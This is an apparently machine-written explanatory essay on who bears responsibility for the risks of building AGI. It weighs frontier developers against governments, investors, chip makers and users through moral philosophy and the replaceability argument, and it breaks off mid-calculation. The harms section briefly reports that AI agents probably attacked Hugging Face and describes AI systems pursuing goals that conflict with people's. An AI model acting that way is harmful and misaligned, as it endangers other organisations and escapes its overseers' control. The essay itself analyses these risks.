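# Who bears responsibility for the risks of building AGI: the few leading developers, or others as well

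## Who is building AGI, and what responsibility means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A few companies, most of them American, are trying to build it, and some of their leaders say it could end in catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to a March 2025 TIME survey of their views. All three companies continued trying to build AGI. No electorate or public authority gave them the task. People disagree about whether responsibility for the risk lies with these companies, with governments or with many others as well.

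### AGI and superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre (2025) objects in *Keep the Future Human* that defining AGI as "human-level" leaves open which humans and which tasks. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, would require all three of these properties, each at or above the level of the most capable people: autonomy (the system acts without supervision), generality (it works across many fields) and intelligence (it is good at mental tasks). A system that proves new theorems but needs a person to check its office work would not be AGI under that definition. Company leaders tend to talk about jobs instead. According to TIME, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expected in early 2025 that within four years their systems would do most work that needs only a laptop at least as well as people do.

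Test results have not settled whether AGI exists. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, when the test software let the model carry its earlier reasoning forward. With the default software it scored 62.7%, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. In November, Kelly Hong of the research institute Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the institute for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the institute's standard for an employee. That same month, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) said that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Both claims can be true of the same model, so people who accept every test result can still disagree about whether AGI exists.

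Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Aguirre expects such systems to run hundreds of times faster than people and to be able to replace whole companies or nations. The magazine New Humanist includes continual self-improvement in its definition, whereas Aguirre treats self-improvement as the likely way to reach superintelligence.

### The frontier developers and their decisions

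A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Sources differ on how many there are. Michael Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, calls the frontier "a two-horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts three big American laboratories, with Google as the third, and the Chinese business site TMTPost, in *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026), adds xAI, which has merged with Musk's SpaceX. At least five companies have said they aim to build AGI. Aguirre notes that DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with AGI as their goal, and that Meta has said it plans to develop AGI and release it openly. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also train large general models.

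The Epoch Capabilities Index is one measure of the gaps between developers. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a developer can inflate its score somewhat by training for the benchmarks. Parekh reports that the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied at about 174 in late November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Google has released newer models since. Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed models by an average of 8 points in the first months of 2026, or about four months of progress.

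No developer stays in the lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. An argument about "the leader" may therefore apply to a different company by the time anyone acts on it.

Each developer makes four decisions largely alone, and one is what to train. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, found no formal agreement among the companies to pause or slow down as of August 2026. The White House was then planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, but after the companies had trained them.

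A developer also decides when to start using a model internally. In November OpenAI published an internal measure of its models' progress, and Parekh points out that an unreleased model scored better on it than any publicly available model. Staff can use such a model, including for work on its successor, before most outsiders know what it can do.

The companies have made different choices about release. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Any paying customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, as PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in January 2025 that spreading advanced AI widely is safer. He pointed to open-source models,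 whose weights a company cannot take back once it has published them.

All of this depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Most developers set it out in a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards the company needs at each level of capability. TIME found in March 2025 that none of these policies had the force of law, and legislators have only since begun to attach duties to them. Two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR, tested Fable 5.2 before its release, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic still made the decision to release it.

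### The feared harms

The worries fall roughly into three groups. Loss of control is the most discussed. A system's goals may differ from those its makers intended, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles, including people. This fear became more concrete in 2026, when OpenAI reported that its own agents had probably attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Misuse means people using a capable system to, say, design new weapons or break into a nuclear arsenal. Concentrated power means that a handful of companies, or the governments that take them over, could end up running most of the economy. Aguirre argues that many of these dangers would remain even if researchers learned to make AI reliably do what people want. That seems right for misuse and concentrated power, since such a system would also obey people with bad intentions.

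Some of the people closest to the work have estimated the risk. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Musk gave a 20 per cent chance of human "annihilation" in February 2025. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years if superintelligence arrives. These figures describe different events over different periods, and none comes from a calculation that an outsider could check. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the risk well below 1 per cent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, although the head of Google's own AI laboratory had signed the extinction statement.

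### Five questions inside one word

That laboratory head, Demis Hassabis, also said in February 2025 that the people leading this technology have a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much". He might have meant that they cause the danger, that they will deserve the blame, or that they have to prevent the harm. His call for new governing bodies suggests a fourth meaning, that they control a decision that belongs to others.

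These meanings of responsibility can apply to different people. Suppose a power company owns a dam above a town, and engineers built it sixty years ago with a spillway too small for today's storms. Those engineers helped cause the danger, and the present owner adds to it by keeping the reservoir full to earn more. The engineers may not be to blame, since they followed the best knowledge of their day, but a manager who ignored an inspector's warning last year has no such excuse. Whoever can lower the water has a duty to act before the next storm, including staff who joined last week and have done nothing wrong. The law determines who pays for flooded houses, and it can charge the owner without proof of fault or pass the bill to taxpayers.

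None of this settles how high the water should be allowed to rise. The owner's engineers know the dam best, but the townspeople would drown if it failed, so they have a strong claim to decide, directly or through a regulator, what risk they will accept.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame for something already done. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent harm or put it right, whether or not one is to blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others, as distinct from the skill to make it well.

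The worst harms that people fear from AGI have not happened, so no one can yet be held responsible for them. For now, critics can object to risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. Much of the dispute is therefore about who must act and who has the right to decide.

### The problem of many hands

In a government or a large company, thousands of people each do a little, and no one of them seems answerable for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). His later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), applies the idea to oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks. Punishing individuals risks hitting people who could not have prevented the harm, while punishing only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or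 equally excused.

Thompson still thinks individuals escape responsibility too easily. On the standard view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Each condition gives people a possible excuse, and Thompson answers these excuses in turn.

People who say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" mean that their act made no difference. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for every possible substitute, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to cause the same outcome. His argument is about blame and does not show that holding back would have made anyone safer. That distinction matters for companies that say a rival would build AGI anyway.

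Executives can be responsible for mistakes they didn't specifically foresee. The head of an oil company need not have known which precaution a drilling crew would skip; it is enough that the crew had strong reasons to hurry and that mistakes of this kind were likely. AI companies are in a similar position, since Helen Toner of Georgetown University told TIME that AI teams have repeatedly had to cut corners to launch before a competitor. When people say they had no choice, they usually mean only that their options were bad. Thompson uses Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, and holds that the captain is still responsible for choosing between the options he had. Amodei describes his own position in much the same way, saying that humanity may lose control if he builds too fast, and that authoritarian countries could win if he builds too slowly.

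After a great disaster, everyone's faults added together can seem too small to account for the damage. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, doubt that such shortfalls are as common as philosophers claim. In other work, they distinguish a "responsibility void", where none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from cases where different people are responsible for different features of it. The second description seems to fit AI better. One person may be responsible for skipping a test and another for the release date, even if nobody is responsible for "the risk from AGI" as a whole.

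Thompson proposes assigning responsibility in advance. An organisation should give named people the job of watching for dangerous structures and correcting them, so that everyone knows whom to hold to account if those people fail. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people learn most about an organisation by being close to it. AGI adds another obstacle. An oil company or a government department has someone at the top who can appoint an overseer, but rival companies in more than one country are building AGI, and no one has authority over all of them.

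### Four views

People give four main answers to the question of who is responsible for the risks of building AGI. The first is that the developers nearest to AGI bear a special responsibility, because they create the danger and are best placed to stop it. The second is that a careful developer is right to build AGI, since less careful ones will build it anyway and it is better for the careful ones to be ahead. The third is that no company, however careful, has the right to impose such a risk on people who have not consented to it. The fourth is that governments, investors, suppliers and users share responsibility with developers, or that AGI needs no rules beyond those that already govern dangerous products.

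## The case that the nearest developers bear special responsibility

People who place special responsibility on the developers nearest to AGI can give six reasons: these companies know the most about the danger, control the systems, are best able to prevent harm, create the risk, profit from it, and chose to do this work. The reasons come from different parts of ethics and support different duties, so a company that rebuts one still has to answer the others.

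In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asks who has "remedial responsibility", a special obligation, not shared equally by everyone, to put a bad situation right. Philosophers developed most theories of this kind for suffering that already exists, such as poverty or sweatshop labour. With AGI, the bad situation is a risk of catastrophe for billions of people. It is easier for a company to deny that this risk is serious than to deny a famine, so the argument is strongest against companies whose own leaders say the risk is real.

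### Six grounds

In "The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists" (2003), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argues that scientists are not exempt from everyone's duty to avoid recklessness and negligence. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with others, and negligence means failing to foresee a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen. When the work is new, scientists are often the only people who could foresee its dangers. They could hand that job to outsiders, but the outsiders would then need a say over the research, which would reduce the scientists' freedom. A frontier developer is in this position whenever it has a model that nobody outside the company has tested. Its knowledge gives it a duty to look for dangerous abilities and to warn people who could do something about them.

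Control matters because other people depend on how a company uses it. Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities towards anyone whose interests depend on their actions and choices, including strangers to whom they have promised nothing. The essay *The Vulnerability Principle* explains that, for Goodin, a person is always vulnerable to a particular agent and with respect to a particular threat. A farmer who has never used a chatbot can be vulnerable to a company on another continent if its model could help someone make a weapon, so the company's duty extends far beyond its customers.

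A developer can also give up control, as Meta does when it publishes a model's weights. Meta has then helped to cause whatever happens next, but Goodin's principle applies mainly before publication, when other people still depend on its choice.

Goodin calls the "special ability to help" the crucial factor in assigning a duty to one person rather than another. *The Vulnerability Principle* illustrates this with an airline passenger who suddenly stops breathing. The duty to help falls most heavily on a doctor or anyone else trained in resuscitation, even though none of them caused the emergency. A philosopher without that training has an excuse. Developers have several such abilities. They can delay a release, restrict who may use a model, guard its weights against theft or move staff from raising capability to improving reliability. These steps mostly reduce the risk from a company's own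 models. How much they reduce the overall risk from AGI depends on whether a rival would build it anyway.

Developers also create the risk. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) uses the term "liability model" for the standard view that people are responsible for harm they caused knowingly and freely. She finds this model insufficient for sweatshops, because clothes pass through so many firms before they reach the shop. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The chain is much shorter for frontier AI, where a few companies decide to train the most capable models and know what critics fear. The liability model therefore seems to fit these companies better than it fits a clothing brand.

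Developers often answer that competition leaves them no choice. Factory owners have the same excuse in Young's example, since a rival will undercut any owner who pays for better ventilation. She gives it some weight because these owners are small actors, often close to insolvency, in a system that others dominate. Frontier developers have more in common with the big brands at the top of that system. They compete hard with one another, so the excuse has some force, but it is weaker for them than for the factory owners because they have more power to set terms.

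If a company gains from exposing others to danger, it seems fair that it should bear the cost of protecting them. Miller includes benefit among the sources of responsibility in his later book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). Even if a developer has yet to make a profit, its owners stand to gain enormously if AGI succeeds, which creates a conflict of interest. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years on the teams that prepared for AI smarter than people, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people with vast amounts of money or power at stake should never make decisions about such dangers by themselves. If he is right, the prospect of profit also makes a company a worse judge of whether its own system is safe.

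The leading developers chose their role. In 2015, according to TIME, Sam Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI the same year. People commonly think that special duties come from choices like this, as they do from promises and contracts. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* reports that Goodin rejects this view. A companion essay, *Professional Responsibilities*, explains that he bases the duties of doctors and lawyers on how much their clients depend on them. If Goodin is right, choosing the role adds little to a duty that already exists. The choice still matters for blame, because a founder who warned of the danger in advance can hardly claim later that he didn't know about it.

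### How the grounds combine

Miller's "connection theory" decides who must act by looking for any link between an agent and the people in trouble. The agent may have caused the problem, be to blame for it, be able to fix it, or belong to the same community as the victims. His 2007 book adds two more links, benefit and outcome responsibility. An agent has outcome responsibility when the consequences of an act count as its own, even if it did nothing wrong. No link automatically takes priority, but the case for holding an agent responsible is strong when several apply to the same agent.

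Thom Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* (2002), objects that Miller's theory can excuse the culprit. A state that is to blame for suffering it caused may have no duty to relieve it because some other state has a stronger connection. Similarly, if a government were better able than a developer to contain a dangerous AI model, the developer might seem free to leave the job to officials. One way to avoid this is to say that whoever can contain the model fastest should do so, and the company that built it should pay. Brooks also points out that no international mechanism exists to hold states to such duties. The same is true of companies building AGI in different countries.

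In Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting together. She would resist singling out one culprit. Punishing a brutal factory manager, for example, does not excuse the brands that buy from the factory. But shares of responsibility can differ in size, and a fuller version of her essay, from 2006, gives four considerations for working out what each agent should do: power over the process, privilege gained from it, interest in changing it, and the ability to draw on existing organisations. Developers have a great deal of power and privilege, so on Young's theory they have the largest part in a common effort that still involves everyone else.

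### Five parties compared

Suppose a frontier developer plans to train a model that may have dangerous abilities. A chip maker sells it the processors, an investor funds it, its home government could regulate it, and an ordinary user pays for a subscription. The ratings below are rough judgements of how strongly each ground for responsibility applies.

| Ground | Developer | Chip maker | Investor | Government | User |
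|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the danger | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Controls the system | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Can prevent harm | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creates the risk | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Profits | High | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Chose the role | High | Medium | High | Low | Low |

No other party rates above the developer on any ground, and no one rates below the user. Those two positions therefore stay the same however much weight one gives to profit compared with, say, knowledge. (Someone who uses a model to attack a hospital is a different case, since that person creates a new risk.)

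The order of the parties in between depends on which ground for responsibility matters most. Someone who gives the most weight to profit will rank the investor and the chip maker above the government. The chip maker is paid whether or not AGI ever arrives. It may also have more power than the table shows, because a supplier with few competitors could slow many developers at once by withholding chips. But it knows little about how its customers use them.

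The government's position is the hardest to settle. It rates low on choice because it did not choose to build AGI, but protecting the public was already its job. If an assigned role counts as much as a chosen one, the government's responsibility comes close to the developer's. The two also have different powers to prevent harm. A developer can hold back its own model without waiting for a law, but only a government can bind every company in its territory, including those that disagree. Young makes a similar point about factories, where a legal minimum lets decent employers treat workers well without fear that less scrupulous ones will undersell them. The developer therefore seems best placed to address the danger from one particular model, and the government the danger from a race between companies.

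### What 272 experts said

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a panel of specialists a similar question. They ran a Delphi study, a multi-round survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

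For each risk, the experts rated the responsibility of seven types of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose AI received medians of 4 to 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) also received medians of 4 to 5 on most risks. People who are affected by AI but do not necessarily use it received medians of 2 to 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them, along with users, the most vulnerable.

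The experts' comments help explain the scores. One compared AI to social media, where individuals spread false stories but the platform is the best place to intervene. Another thought governance actors had even more responsibility than private companies, because protecting the public is ultimately their job. A third warned that assigning responsibility to affected people, who have little power to reduce the risk, could add to the harm. Young would partly disagree, since she gives sweatshop workers a share of responsibility on the grounds that they have the strongest interest in change and know the factories from inside. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a citizen who cannot make a model safer can still campaign for a law.

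These results broadly match the table, with the developer at the top and the government close behind. They are less informative about the parties in between, partly because the seven types of actor did not include investors. Suppliers of computing power or data received comparatively low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues grouped them together, even though a chip supplier and a data supplier can do quite different things about a risk.

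The design of the question also partly explains the high scores for developers. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked experts for a single number. A company that builds a system has capability and causal influence, so even an expert who doubted its obligation would score it fairly high. The survey also did not separate the developers nearest to AGI from those further behind, so it supports the claim that general-purpose developers bear special responsibility, but not the narrower claim that the leaders among them bear more than the rest.

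The panel may also have been more worried than other experts would be. Every member specialised in AI harms, some put themselves forward, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Their opinion is good evidence about who has the skill to reduce a risk and whose actions contribute to it, but weaker evidence about who ought to act, because that depends on values as well as facts. Saeri and colleagues accept that more data would not settle whether an infrastructure supplier is responsible, for instance, because the answer depends partly on how much weight one gives to distant causes.

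They also argue that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Under competitive pressure, developers may then lobby governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups with the highest ratings, could fail together.

### What company leaders say

Leaders of several developers had accepted parts of this case by early 2025, when TIME collected their statements. Hassabis thought the field's leaders had too much responsibility and wanted governments to monitor AI together through new institutions like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Amodei was torn between building too fast and too slowly, and said that "almost every decision I make is balanced on the edge of a knife". Musk said he had always considered AI an existential risk, and that this was "turning out to be true". Zuckerberg argued for spreading advanced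 AI widely because he had a different fear, that a single company or government would control it.

All four accept that their choices matter a great deal, but they draw different conclusions. Hassabis wants to share the responsibility with governments, while Zuckerberg's answer would leave every company, including his own, with less control. Satya Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, is a large investor in OpenAI, expected the courts to provide much of the restraint, because legal problems would hold up powerful systems before they became dangerous.

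Helen Toner sees a gap between the idealism of such statements and the business logic behind the companies' decisions. The statements are better evidence of what these leaders knew than of what they will do, so they are useful to anyone who later has to judge whether a company acted recklessly.

### The atomic scientists

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told TIME that many AI leaders now face an "Oppenheimer moment", in which the builders of a technology realise they are losing control of it. The physicists who built the atomic bomb debated their own responsibility in detail and reached different conclusions.

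In June 1945, a committee of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck sent the American government a report on the atomic bomb. They thought they were obliged to speak because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of humanity had not heard about, though they claimed no special authority over national policy. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries, before any use against Japan.

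A month later, Leo Szilard and dozens of his colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Saunders recounts that the petition never reached Truman, and that General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

Joseph Rotblat explains in "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985) that he joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt, he saw no reason to stay and left. Most of his colleagues stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and Rotblat believed that the majority were content to let others decide how to use it.

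Between them, these scientists acted on two of the six grounds. Franck's committee spoke up because of what it knew, and Rotblat left because he did not want to keep helping to create the danger. None of them had much control. Szilard could only ask the president to wait, whereas the head of an AI company can often delay a model by giving an order. An executive's position today is closer to Groves's than to Szilard's, so the precedent fits a company's researchers better than its leaders. If people with so little power had a duty to speak, those who can stop the work would seem to have a heavier duty.

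The comparison fails in other ways too. Germany's retreat gave Rotblat a clear moment to leave, but an AI company has several rivals, and no single event would end the race. The bomb was also built to destroy, while AGI might cure diseases, so a developer that stops gives up possible benefits as well as avoiding dangers. Physicists could calculate some of the bomb's effects before they tested it, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will do.

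### Rules for a company in a race

Saunders used to imagine himself as a physicist on the bomb project, and he wrote his eight principles with that history in mind. He distrusts simply choosing whatever seems likely to have the best consequences, because people inside a race may be misinformed or deceiving themselves. He prefers rules that would limit the damage if they turned out to be wrong.

Under two of his principles, a company making any decision that risks disaster should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority it can get, and should impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He suggests that benefits ten times as large as the harms might be enough, provided the company is confident that its estimates are not wrong by a factor of ten. He also ranks kinds of evidence, placing safety arguments that are backed by tests and broadly accepted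 by the scientific community near the top. Patching one dangerous behaviour without explaining it ranks far lower, since the model may have many similar faults. A general feeling that the system is probably fine ranks last.

Four more principles concern racing, which he defines as doing something otherwise harmful because it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. A company in a race should write down in advance when it would stop. It should keep checking how close its rivals really are, weigh how much worse their victory would be against the dangers of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. A company that stops could keep its laboratory open and have staff make existing models more reliable instead of training more capable ones. The last two principles are to give no power to unaccountable people and to notice when you can no longer keep to your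 own principles.

Saunders judged OpenAI by these rules. An early draft of its safety framework did not specify whether the company would release a model it had rated "Critical", a level that included systems able to help cause millions of deaths. When staff discussed the draft, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release models rated "High" or "Critical" unless the company could first reduce the risk. OpenAI adopted one, and he gives the company credit for it. But the chief executive remained the main decision-maker and could overrule the internal safety group. Saunders later resigned. This is one former employee's account, but it shows that the grounds for responsibility may not all apply to the same people within a company, since those who knew most about the danger did not control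 the release.

### Ability without authority

A critic could accept all six grounds and still object that being able to prevent harm does not give anyone the right to decide for others, just as the engineers' superior knowledge of the dam did not entitle them to decide how much risk the town should take.

The objection is right that none of the six grounds gives a company authority to decide what chance of catastrophe the public should accept. But most of the duties that follow from those grounds do not require such authority. A company can test a model thoroughly, publish what it finds, protect the weights or postpone its own release without anyone's permission. If it holds back, others may lose some benefits for a time, but it does not expose them to a danger they never agreed to. Going ahead does expose them, so the lack of authority is a stronger reason against building than against waiting.

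Until a public body has the power to rule on a training run, the decision falls to the developer, whether or not it has any right to make it. Being able to decide gives the developer a further duty to help create a body that could decide with more legitimacy.

Saunders applied this test to Anthropic in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division to advise the state's attorney general. Anthropic successfully argued for removing the division, saying that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm start-ups and innovation. Saunders considered OpenAI's opposition to the bill much worse, and he credited Anthropic with reassessing the bill fairly after the amendments. But he thought a company worried about a badly designed agency should have proposed a better one, or at least asked for lower fines so that the agency's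 mistakes would do less damage.

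## The case for careful developers building because others will

Some people who fear that AGI could be catastrophic are building it anyway, because they think the world is safer if they take part. They argue that if they stayed out, less careful companies would still build it. The danger of AGI depends on how its makers train, test and guard it, so a careful leading company can lower the total risk even though it adds one more competitor.

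The replaceability argument claims only that an act does little harm because someone else would do it anyway. Musk seems to have relied on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that he has attributed his own participation to a belief that the race would happen without him. If he is right, xAI does little extra harm, but to do any good it would also have to be more careful than whoever would have taken its place.

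Altman and Hassabis also need this kind of argument, since both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and kept building it. Zuckerberg needs one less, because his aim of keeping any single company or government from controlling AI doesn't require Meta to be more careful than its rivals.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how he and Anthropic's other founders responded to the dilemma of building too fast or too slowly. They decided to build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top".

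The follow-up essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how one company could make its rivals safer. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its good practices attract talented staff, which gives other companies a reason to match those practices, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Once a few recruits have cited a practice, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. This is his recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits.

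A careful company could lower the risk by building the most dangerous systems itself or by changing how its rivals build theirs. Amodei's "race to the top" relies mostly on the second, and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic therefore does not have to win for the strategy to do some good. Amodei thinks it still works if Anthropic is behind, but less powerfully.

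### Joining without thinking it safe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, after about seven years at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, much of it spent researching AI risk. In an essay about the move, he put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought Anthropic itself might cause the disaster, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also did not think the medical and economic benefits currently justified the danger. The only good reason he could see for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it instead.

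Carlsmith still judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, publish what it finds, set an example in testing and support regulation with unusual credibility. He expected Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors, and thought it outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. But he was wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things that would cripple it commercially.

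He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He added that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) shows why that is hard to work out. The simple method compares the person who takes a job with the person who would otherwise have had it, but leaves out what that second person does instead. They may take a post that a third person would have filled, so one decision can set off a chain of replacements. Without Anthropic, some of its researchers might be making OpenAI's models safer and others making Google's more capable.

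Carlsmith also believes that people can do good work at a company that does harm overall, so some of his reasons for joining Anthropic are not reasons for Anthropic to exist.

### George the chemist

Philosophers debated this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate who can't find work. George is in poor health, and his wife has to support him and their small children, which strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older chemist replies that the laboratory's work will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

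A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would tell George to take the job because the research would go more slowly and his family would be better off. This advice rests on a principle Williams calls "negative responsibility", which holds that if people are responsible for anything, they are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the extra weapons research that his more zealous replacement carries out.

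Williams thinks this is wrong, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do rather than for what other people do. George may have built his life partly around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons. The consequentialist asks him to put that opposition aside because of what another chemist plans to do. According to Williams, this attacks George's integrity, since his actions would no longer come from his own convictions. The objection doesn't depend on George feeling bad, because a consequentialist can add his unhappiness to the calculation and still tell him to take the job.

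The two sides can therefore agree on every fact, including that the laboratory would do less damage with George working there, but they disagree about whether that is enough to determine what he should do.

Williams accepts that integrity can be outweighed. In his other example, a traveller called Jim meets an army captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will free the rest. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it, but finds this less obvious than a utilitarian would. Many lives may also depend on a frontier developer's choice. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while the developer can only guess what its rivals would do. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, whereas most of the people at risk from AGI have not asked the developer to take part.

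George differs from a careful developer in ways that support each side of the argument. Amodei went into AI hoping to speed up the search for cures, so building it carefully fits his commitments. The objection from integrity applies better to Carlsmith, who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet. On the other hand, George would do good by working less zealously than his replacement would. A company that wants to stay at the front has to keep up with the others, so it must get its safety benefit from something other than working slowly.

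### Does it really make no difference?

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a weapons scientist who used the same excuse, that someone else would do the work anyway. Glover (2003), the Polish translation (*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*), points out that a hired killer or someone who ran a gas chamber could use it too, since someone else will always be willing to take the job.

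Glover still takes the consequentialist side. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that on his view an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But such acts are rarer than people think, because the excuse leaves out side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work could do more useful research elsewhere. Accepting makes the work more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion, while refusing on principle might slightly discredit it. Refusing also lets him campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. And if he takes the job intending to work slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, a habit that may spread to the rest of his life.

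Glover admits that side effects don't always decide the matter. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still have good reason to accept, but many people would notice what someone as famous as Bertrand Russell did. The head of a frontier developer is much closer to Russell than to the unknown scientist. Investors may decide that AGI is a sound business if such a person enters the race, and governments may take the danger more seriously if one leaves and explains why.

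Glover calls this kind of influence a "spiral" if it reinforces itself, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Amodei hopes to start a spiral towards safety, but a new competitor could also start one towards faster development.

Critics of the replaceability argument often ask what would happen if everyone acted on it, but Glover doesn't find this question much help. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because it thinks every country should, and then be destroyed because no other country did. Carlsmith similarly argues that some AI competitors seem determined to build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, so a company that stops because it wishes they all would may find that nobody follows.

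### An invented calculation

Simple arithmetic shows what the case for entry depends on. Every figure here is invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. Before the careful company enters, a careless one is certain to lead, so the risk is 20 per cent. Entry gives the careful company an even chance of leading, and the risk falls to 15 per cent:

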